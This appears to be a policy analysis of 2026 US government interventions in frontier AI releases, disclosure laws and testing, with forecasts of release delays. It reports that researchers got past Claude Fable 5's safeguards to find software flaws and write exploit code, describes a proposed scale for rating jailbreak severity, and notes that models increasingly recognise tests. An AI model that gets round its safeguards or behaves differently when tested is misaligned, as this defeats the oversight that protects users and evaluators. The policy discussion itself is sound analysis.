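Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and had given selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes the requirement. Anthropic could not check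 users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter did not specify the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later traced the action to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

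Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 barely hindered attackers using that technique. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and officials described their own reasoning only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision, a step the law did not require for this kind of letter (S&P Global, 2026).

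Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

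In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. The conditions include no test score, so another developer could not tell from them what would get its own model withdrawn.

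Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases, because no company can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of these bypasses, known as jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
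- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. If the government had accepted such a scale beforehand, officials might have asked for a fix while the model stayed on sale. But the scale would need regular adjustment. A jailbreak that adds a lot to what weaker models can do today would score lower next year if those models had caught up, even though it could do just as much damage. The government would still have to choose the score that justifies a withdrawal.

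The legal basis was uncertain too. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export rules may not fit access to an AI model, because the outputs a foreign user might obtain do not exist yet. A government without a clear test or clear legal authority can still act quickly, as this one did, but its decision is harder to predict or challenge.

### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

By June 24 the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy made the request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026)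 reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the government would approve access "customer by customer".

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the preview to around 20 companies on June 26. Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch that day. The general release followed on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so the request delayed public access by 13 days.

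No official published a test result or a threshold that GPT-5.6 had crossed. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) placed the model below the Critical level for hacking in the company's own policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. The company may therefore have wanted some caution anyway, although it objected to making this kind of government process permanent.

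During the preview, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' source called the outcome a green light. A White House official rejected that, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Export licence requirement | Request to the company |
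| Evidence made public | One report of a jailbreak | None beyond general security concerns |
| Published threshold | None | None |
| Effect on the public | Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days | Release 13 days later |
| What came before the end of the restriction | New classifier, government tests and company promises | More government tests and meetings |

An agreed process would not necessarily have been quicker. If OpenAI had started a full 30-day review on June 26, GPT-5.6 would have come out on July 26, more than two weeks later than it did. To keep its original launch date, the company would have had to hand over the model by May 27, while it was still doing its own tests. A predictable review is mostly a matter of planning, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider adding up to 30 days to their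 release timelines.

### A testing framework with secret metrics

On August 3 the White House said it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not publish the document, the metrics or a date for companies to start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests cover models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release the framework.

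Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the arrangement effectively a licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers or who may see it. A longer version, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But Conner argues that a company could not easily refuse to volunteer when asked two weeks after the government had shut down its rival's best models.

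*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached a similar conclusion in June. Kessler's testimony also supports it. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order.

The description fits June better than the months since. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed the delays they announced between August and November to their own test results, incidents and safeguards. Neither mentioned a government refusal, though there may have been one they did not disclose. A formal licensing system would at least produce decisions that a company could appeal. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever a president restricts a model.

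### Planning a release around a secret test

A secret metric can delay a developer more than a published one with the same threshold. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on September 1, and the model has a 30 percent chance of failing the government's test and needing six weeks of repairs. If the test is public, the company can run it in June, finish any repairs by the end of July, complete a 30-day government review in August and launch on time whether or not the model needs repairs.

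If the test is secret and the company submits the model in early August, it learns of a failure only around September 1. Six weeks of repairs and a second 30-day review then delay the launch by 72 days. With a 30 percent chance of failure, the average delay is about 22 days. The company may also have to guess what to repair, and if it does not know how far the model fell short, it may make the safeguards much stricter than necessary and block useful work.

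Without a metric or anyone to intervene, the company would launch on September 1 even if the model was dangerous. In June 2026 the government intervened without a metric, so developers could not estimate the delay.

| Before submitting a model, can the developer... | No metric, officials may intervene | Secret metric | Published metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| run the test itself? | No | No | Yes |
| estimate how long approval will take? | No | Partly, if the review has a time limit | Yes |
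| show that officials applied the threshold wrongly? | No | Only if it learns the threshold | Yes |

The order reduces the problem by letting developers ask during development whether a model is likely to be covered, and by letting the government share its assessments "as appropriate". A company that got a detailed answer in June could avoid most of the 72 days, but it might have trouble using the answer. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that most lab staff don't have clearances, so the people who could fix the model might not be allowed to see why it had failed.

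Governments have good reasons to keep the questions in a hacking test secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and attackers might learn something from them. But a government can still publish what the test measures and the passing score, just as driving examiners publish the faults that fail a candidate without announcing the route.

The current framework also has the NSA both set the standard and judge whether models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The article proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and do not depend on AI companies for funding. It also calls for published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get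 models early. Outside assessment would take extra time, as the article acknowledges, but it could give independent experts a reason to trust a result even if the test questions stay secret.

Some companies would apparently accept stricter rules in return for clearer ones. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the proposed vetting system made some in the industry miss the kind of regulation they faced under President Joe Biden. Chemical companies that prefer to launch in the EU, despite its heavier testing requirements, may be making a similar choice.

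### California's disclosure law

California chose to collect evidence before setting a safety threshold. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use, and report on those assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not approve models and has not set a safety threshold that they must meet.

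Under California's SB 53, companies choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach on the grounds that lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, but may leave people exposed to serious dangers if they wait. The report argues that SB 53 should be a first step and that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that test and assess models.

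SB 53 is unlikely to delay a release much by itself, because a developer can publish a weak policy, follow it and launch on time. The law affects timing mainly by making a company's own promises enforceable. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February was possible because OpenAI had published a policy that outsiders could compare with its conduct. This gives companies a reason to keep their policies vague, since a company that sets a precise threshold is easier to catch breaking it than one that promises only to use good judgement. California could weaken that incentive by specifying how detailed a policy must be, without choosing the threshold itself.

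Disclosure could also speed up agreement on a metric. If five companies have to publish their thresholds for the same danger, researchers can see where those thresholds already agree, and lawmakers can later start from practices that companies have already tried. This works only if the companies describe their tests in enough detail for others to compare them.

### Hazard levels, outside examiners and a power to block

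By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought disclosure was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk.

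In 2025, Anthropic supported only transparency laws. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what the risks would look like or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview changed that judgement. The argument for the change is strongest for hacking, where models have since broken into real systems, and weaker for loss of control, where Amodei expects serious risks but researchers have much less to test against.

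*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) likewise argues that the June order has the beginnings of a workable system but should have been mandatory. A mandatory system would protect careful developers from losing customers to rivals that skip the tests, but it would also give officials much more power. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. Amodei wants the power limited to the four dangers, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

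Congress would probably have to create that power. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. The Constitution may also affect who bears the burden of proof. If courts treated a model or its outputs as protected speech, a licensing law would probably need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The FDA can refuse a drug when no test can settle whether it is dangerous, but under those requirements an AI regulator might have to allow the release of a model in the same position.

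Outside examiners could help provide trusted checks, whether or not anyone has agreed on a threshold. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private testers that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers could add capacity faster, but companies might choose the most lenient one. An agency would avoid that problem but would have to hire specialists whom AI companies can pay far more. Either would need earlier access to models than many testers have had, or its examinations would further delay release.

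Common hazard levels would go further by requiring every developer to have the same safeguards at the same level of danger. As OpenAI has argued, a developer could then pause to improve its safeguards without falling behind its rivals. But if the levels depended on measurements as uncertain as METR's time horizons, a single model could plausibly fit several levels.

A law that fixed such boundaries now could lock in a poor test. If Congress had adopted the version of the virology test that OpenAI used in 2025, the regulator would have missed o3's improvement over o1. Companies would also have had a reason to train for the legal test, and changing it might have taken new legislation. These risks are a good reason not to write a particular benchmark and score into law, but a much weaker reason not to give examiners access or let a regulator stop a release, because neither requires a fixed test.

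Amodei's proposal would let the agency or the authorised testers update their methods, but the list of four dangers and the computing threshold would presumably be harder to change. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold and escape testing. If lowering the threshold required legislation, it might take several years, which is Amodei's estimate of how long Congress can take to act on AI.

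## Forecasts of release timing as AI testing improves

In mid-2026, AI experts estimated a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the first public release of an AI system by 2030. No published forecast appears to estimate how much time disputed tests will add to a release, or when AI tests will become reliable enough to settle the disputes. Evidence from other products and from the AI releases of 2026 suggests that better tests will slightly lengthen delays where developers can release models freely, and greatly shorten them where a government must approve each model. Until a law requires such approval, most delays will probably last weeks.

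### Published forecasts of restrictions and pauses

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked them when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. Those who expected a restriction soon pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August. Those who expected a longer wait argued that companies' own restraint substitutes for government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

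The forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two days after the survey closed, did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Later in June, before GPT-5.6 was released, the government asked for its release to be staggered, but a request may not count as a restriction.

Other forecasters used different definitions. A June 2026 market on the prediction site Mantic covered whether OpenAI would delay or withdraw a model after a US government request by the end of the year, and GPT-5.6 seems to qualify. Another Mantic market excluded safety decisions that a company made without a government directive, which would rule out the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between August and November. Depending on the definition, an event that the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of happening by 2028 may have happened within a month.

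Published forecasts also cover mandatory tests, government vetoes and pauses in training. The table includes questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, including the user sandman's *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025). It also includes market odds from Mantic's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

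| Event | Who forecast it, and when | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds | Median expert, May–June 2026 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |
| A US federal law, regulation or order mandates safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029 | 114 forecasters, October 2025 | 25% |
| The US government has formal veto power over frontier AI deployment before 2028 | 128 forecasters, October 2025 | 10% |
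| A developer releases a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities | 49 forecasters, October 2025 | 60% |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026 | 129 forecasters, October 2025 | 0.1% |
| OpenAI voluntarily pauses capabilities research before 2027 | Traders, February 2025 | 16% |
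| An international pause on large training runs is in effect on January 1, 2028 | Traders, February 2025 | 5% |
| Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October 2026 | Traders, October 10, 2026 | 40% |

Most of these forecasts predate the incidents of summer 2026 and are probably too low now. In October 2025, forecasters thought a training pause that year was almost impossible, and none happened. A year later, traders thought Anthropic was fairly likely to pause training within three weeks. The delay Anthropic eventually announced began in November. OpenAI paused parts of its training twice in 2026 but continued other research, so people could disagree about whether these pauses fulfilled the 16 percent forecast.

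The question about third-party evaluation comes closest to the state of testing, but it covers only whether an outsider tests every model, and even a poor two-day test might count. The answer would also be yes if just one developer skipped outside testing, so the 60 percent forecast is compatible with most companies having their models tested by outsiders.

### The record of driverless car forecasts

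Surveys of the driverless car industry give some idea of how far to trust such forecasts. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, a 2023 survey of industry leaders, found that their expected dates for cars that need no human driver had slipped by two to three years on average. McKinsey's next survey, *Where to next?*, found that expected adoption dates had slipped by another one to two years for most uses, and that expected development costs had risen.

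The two surveys imply that the forecast date for the cars slipped by three to five years between 2021 and January 2025. About that much time had passed, so the expected wait stayed roughly the same.

In both 2021 and 2023, about 60 percent of respondents named regulation as the biggest bottleneck, while the share naming technology rose from 26 to 32 percent. Regulation was a convenient explanation for companies whose cars were not ready, and it is a weak explanation in the US, where no federal agency had to approve the driving software. The answers may still be accurate for countries that require approval. According to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*, the January 2025 survey sampled 91 decision-makers, with 43 from the EU, 35 from North America and 13 from Asia.

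An average across companies and continents can also obscure a company that is ahead of the others. Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars while the expected dates were slipping. A forecast for "frontier AI" could be wrong in the same way if one developer releases freely while another waits.

The carmakers were mainly wrong about technology, whereas frontier models already exist and the uncertainty is about tests and rules. But people who promise good tests by a certain date may be as optimistic as the carmakers were. Europe's standards bodies have already missed one deadline for AI standards.

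### How much capability a delay is worth

METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months gives a way to express a delay in terms of capability. If a model comes out *d* months late, the longest time horizon will meanwhile have grown by a factor of

2^(d / 3.6)

| Delay | Example | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | The government's request over GPT-5.6 | 9% |
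| 30 days | The longest early access under the June order | 21% |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's pretraining delay | 30% |
| 90 days | The longer waiting period Amodei suggests for internal use | 77% |
| 7.2 months | The extra approval time for the first medical device of its kind | Fourfold |

These figures depend on the trend continuing, and they apply mainly to software tasks with checkable answers. They describe how far the frontier moves during a delay, whether or not the delayed model is at the frontier.

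Delaying a model's release need not delay development. Suppose a regulator holds back a model with a 27-hour horizon for 7.2 months. If the developer keeps working at its usual pace, it will have a 108-hour model by the time the public gets the 27-hour one. If the regulator also stops development, the public will get the 27-hour model on the same date, but the developer will have no better model. If every later model is held back equally long while development continues, the public will get new models at the usual rate, but 7.2 months later than it would have without the delays.

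The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a given level of capability, so its forecasts concern development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) applies the project's model to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

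Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it in place throughout the period of rapid progress. Its six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues during the pause. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. At METR's pace, a three-day delay corresponds to less than 2 percent growth in time horizon, compared with 30 percent for a six-week delay to release.

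Restricting research itself has a larger effect in these models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In an earlier question on Metaculus, 15 forecasters expected artificial general intelligence in April 2028 if three AI labs did not constrain their models' capabilities before 2026, and in May 2030 if they did. No three labs did so, which means nobody can check the May 2030 forecast. The 25-month gap may also partly reflect other differences between the two scenarios.

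### Conditional forecasts for 2027 to 2029

The forecasts below are the author's judgement. They cover major models from US developers and give the delay between the day a model is otherwise ready for customers and its general release. Each range should contain about eight in ten such releases, excluding cancelled models.

"Agreed for some risks" means, for example, that hacking has an agreed metric but loss of human control does not. "Case-by-case intervention" means that officials can ask or order a company to hold back a particular model, but most models need no approval. In late 2026, the US had case-by-case intervention and disputed tests.

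| Rule | State of testing | Likely delay | Compared with late 2026 | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | Disputed | 0–5 weeks | Faster | Few announced delays before 2026; three weeks for OpenAI's open-weight model | Medium |
| Free release | Agreed for some risks | 0–6 weeks | Slightly faster | GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed its developer's own tests | Low to medium |
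| Free release | Broadly agreed | 1–8 weeks | About the same | Economic models in which a fail stops a firm | Low |
| Case by case | Disputed | 0–16 weeks | Unchanged | The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 restrictions; companies' own delays | Medium |
| Case by case | Agreed for some risks | 1–12 weeks | About the same, more predictable | The 30-day access period, plus time for repairs | Low to medium |
| Case by case | Broadly agreed | 2–10 weeks | Fewer long delays | The effect of published guidelines on device approvals | Low |
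| Prior approval | Disputed | 3–18 months | Much slower | First devices of their kind; Europe's device rules | Low to medium |
| Prior approval | Agreed for some risks | 2–9 months | Slower | Devices whose makers had only partial guidance | Low |
| Prior approval | Broadly agreed | 1–4 months | Slightly slower | Quicker device approvals after guidelines | Low |

Better testing adds a little time under free release. Under prior approval, it could cut the delay from 3–18 months to 1–4 months. At METR's doubling time, the frontier would grow 1.2- to 2.2-fold during the shorter delay, compared with 1.8- to 32-fold during the longer one.

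A company would seldom spend 18 months, the upper end of the forecast for prior approval with disputed tests, seeking approval for a model that its own newer models had overtaken. It would probably withdraw the application and submit a successor, as OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2. The public might then skip a generation, and the withdrawn model would count in the statistics as a cancellation instead of a long delay.

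Prior approval could also be quick because the regulator gives way to pressure to approve models, and the lower end of three months allows for this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, so they might approve dangerous models. Westover also accepts that they might pause for too long or treat companies differently.

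The author estimates a 10 percent chance that the US will require prior approval for frontier models by the end of 2027, and a 30 percent chance by the end of 2029. The second figure is well below the experts' 50 percent for 2030 because a single restricted release would satisfy their question. It is higher than the 2025 forecasts might suggest because influential people in the industry now want a government veto. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes five principles for legislation. According to Lifland, the proposals would let the government block commercial releases as well as internal training and deployment that pose an unacceptable risk.

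In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also expects that governments will soon try to control the pace of AI, either because progress alarms policymakers or because harmful incidents continue. Nobody has settled how to do it, and Leicht warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed method if better ones are not ready. In terms of the table, a government could move to prior approval while the tests are still in dispute.

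Hacking is the most likely area for early agreement, because a test can show whether a model broke into a system and the US government already has its own metrics. The author estimates a 40 percent chance of an agreed hacking metric by the end of 2028, and less than a 10 percent chance of broad agreement, including on loss of control, by the end of 2029. Broad agreement is less likely because models increasingly recognise tests and the worst failures cannot be staged safely. The most likely outcome for 2028 and 2029 is therefore case-by-case intervention, with either disputed tests or agreement on hacking alone.

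### Failed tests, internal use and rivals

When a regulator must approve a model before release, an agreed test can lengthen delays if many models fail it. Suppose that without the test, a regulator and a company would spend four months arguing over the evidence before the model was approved. The test takes one month, and a model that fails needs five more months for repairs and a second test. If a share *f* of models fail the first time, the average delay is 1 + 5*f* months. The average is two months if a fifth of models fail, but it exceeds the original four months if more than 60 percent do. The extra delay would be a poor reason to reject the test, because it would come from finding real problems.

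Companies might also keep their best models for themselves. Westover argues that a rule blocking only dangerous deployments discourages companies from releasing models externally, which could leave the public unaware of what the newest ones can do. Keeping a model internal can be attractive because it can speed up the company's own research. METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half after accounting for the company's growing computing power. Even the lower estimate would give a company a good reason to use a model in research while it waits for permission to sell it.

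Rules can cover internal use directly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) describe two such rules, a lag and a freeze. Under a lag, a company may do AI research only with models no more capable than those it had trained some months earlier. A freeze sets a fixed limit on the capability of the models it may use. They distinguish policies that apply only inside the company from those that also cover outside customers. An internal-only lag could bring public release forward relative to internal use, whereas a release rule delays it.

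The third complication is that some developers may not wait. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by November 4. Forecasters had been tracking the possibility of a frontier open-source model for years. In a question from RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, the answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025.

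Foreign open-weight developers limit how long a national rule can keep a capability from the public. If one is four months behind, a seven-month delay to an American model keeps that level of capability off the market for only about four months. For the other three, the delay affects which company supplies it. Customers who cannot use a foreign model, such as government contractors, would still wait the full seven months.

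The follower's four months may not stay fixed, though. Westover says much Chinese progress comes from following American work closely, and puts the US lead at several months. If rivals learn from American models that anyone can query, delaying those models would slow the rivals too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. This advantage makes a slower pace easier for the government to accept, but a company deciding alone whether to wait is more likely to worry about losing customers in the next few months.

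### Signs that would change the forecast

The first sign of agreement on a test would be two rival developers stating in advance what score on the same test would stop a launch. A government publishing the passing score for its hacking test would be a bigger step, because companies could then find and fix failures early. Either would justify narrower forecast ranges for case-by-case intervention. The wider ranges would remain appropriate if companies stopped publishing results or changed their thresholds shortly before each launch.

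If a bill gives a regulator the power to approve AI models, the length of delays depends mainly on what happens when the regulator's time runs out. Suppose the limit is 60 days. If the company may then release the model unless the regulator has shown a danger, the burden of proof stays with the government and delays should stay near two months. If the regulator can keep asking for more evidence, delays could plausibly last as long as those for medical devices.

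If most companies were citing failed tests as their reason for delay by 2028, better testing would be slowing releases under free release, as forecast in the table. If they were still citing incidents and doubts that no test could resolve, the tests would not have improved much.

The gap between internal and public models would show whether release rules were also slowing development. Evaluators inside the companies could publish the time horizon of the best internal model without describing the model. If the best internal model had a time horizon of 54 hours and the best public model had one of 27, the public would be one doubling behind, or about 3.6 months. If the gap grew after a new release rule, that would suggest the rule was delaying customers' access more than research.

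A serious accident could change the forecast fastest. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurs, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15 percent chance of such an event by 2031. A government might then demand proof of safety before anyone had agreed on what counts as proof, in which case the author would expect release delays of 3 to 18 months.
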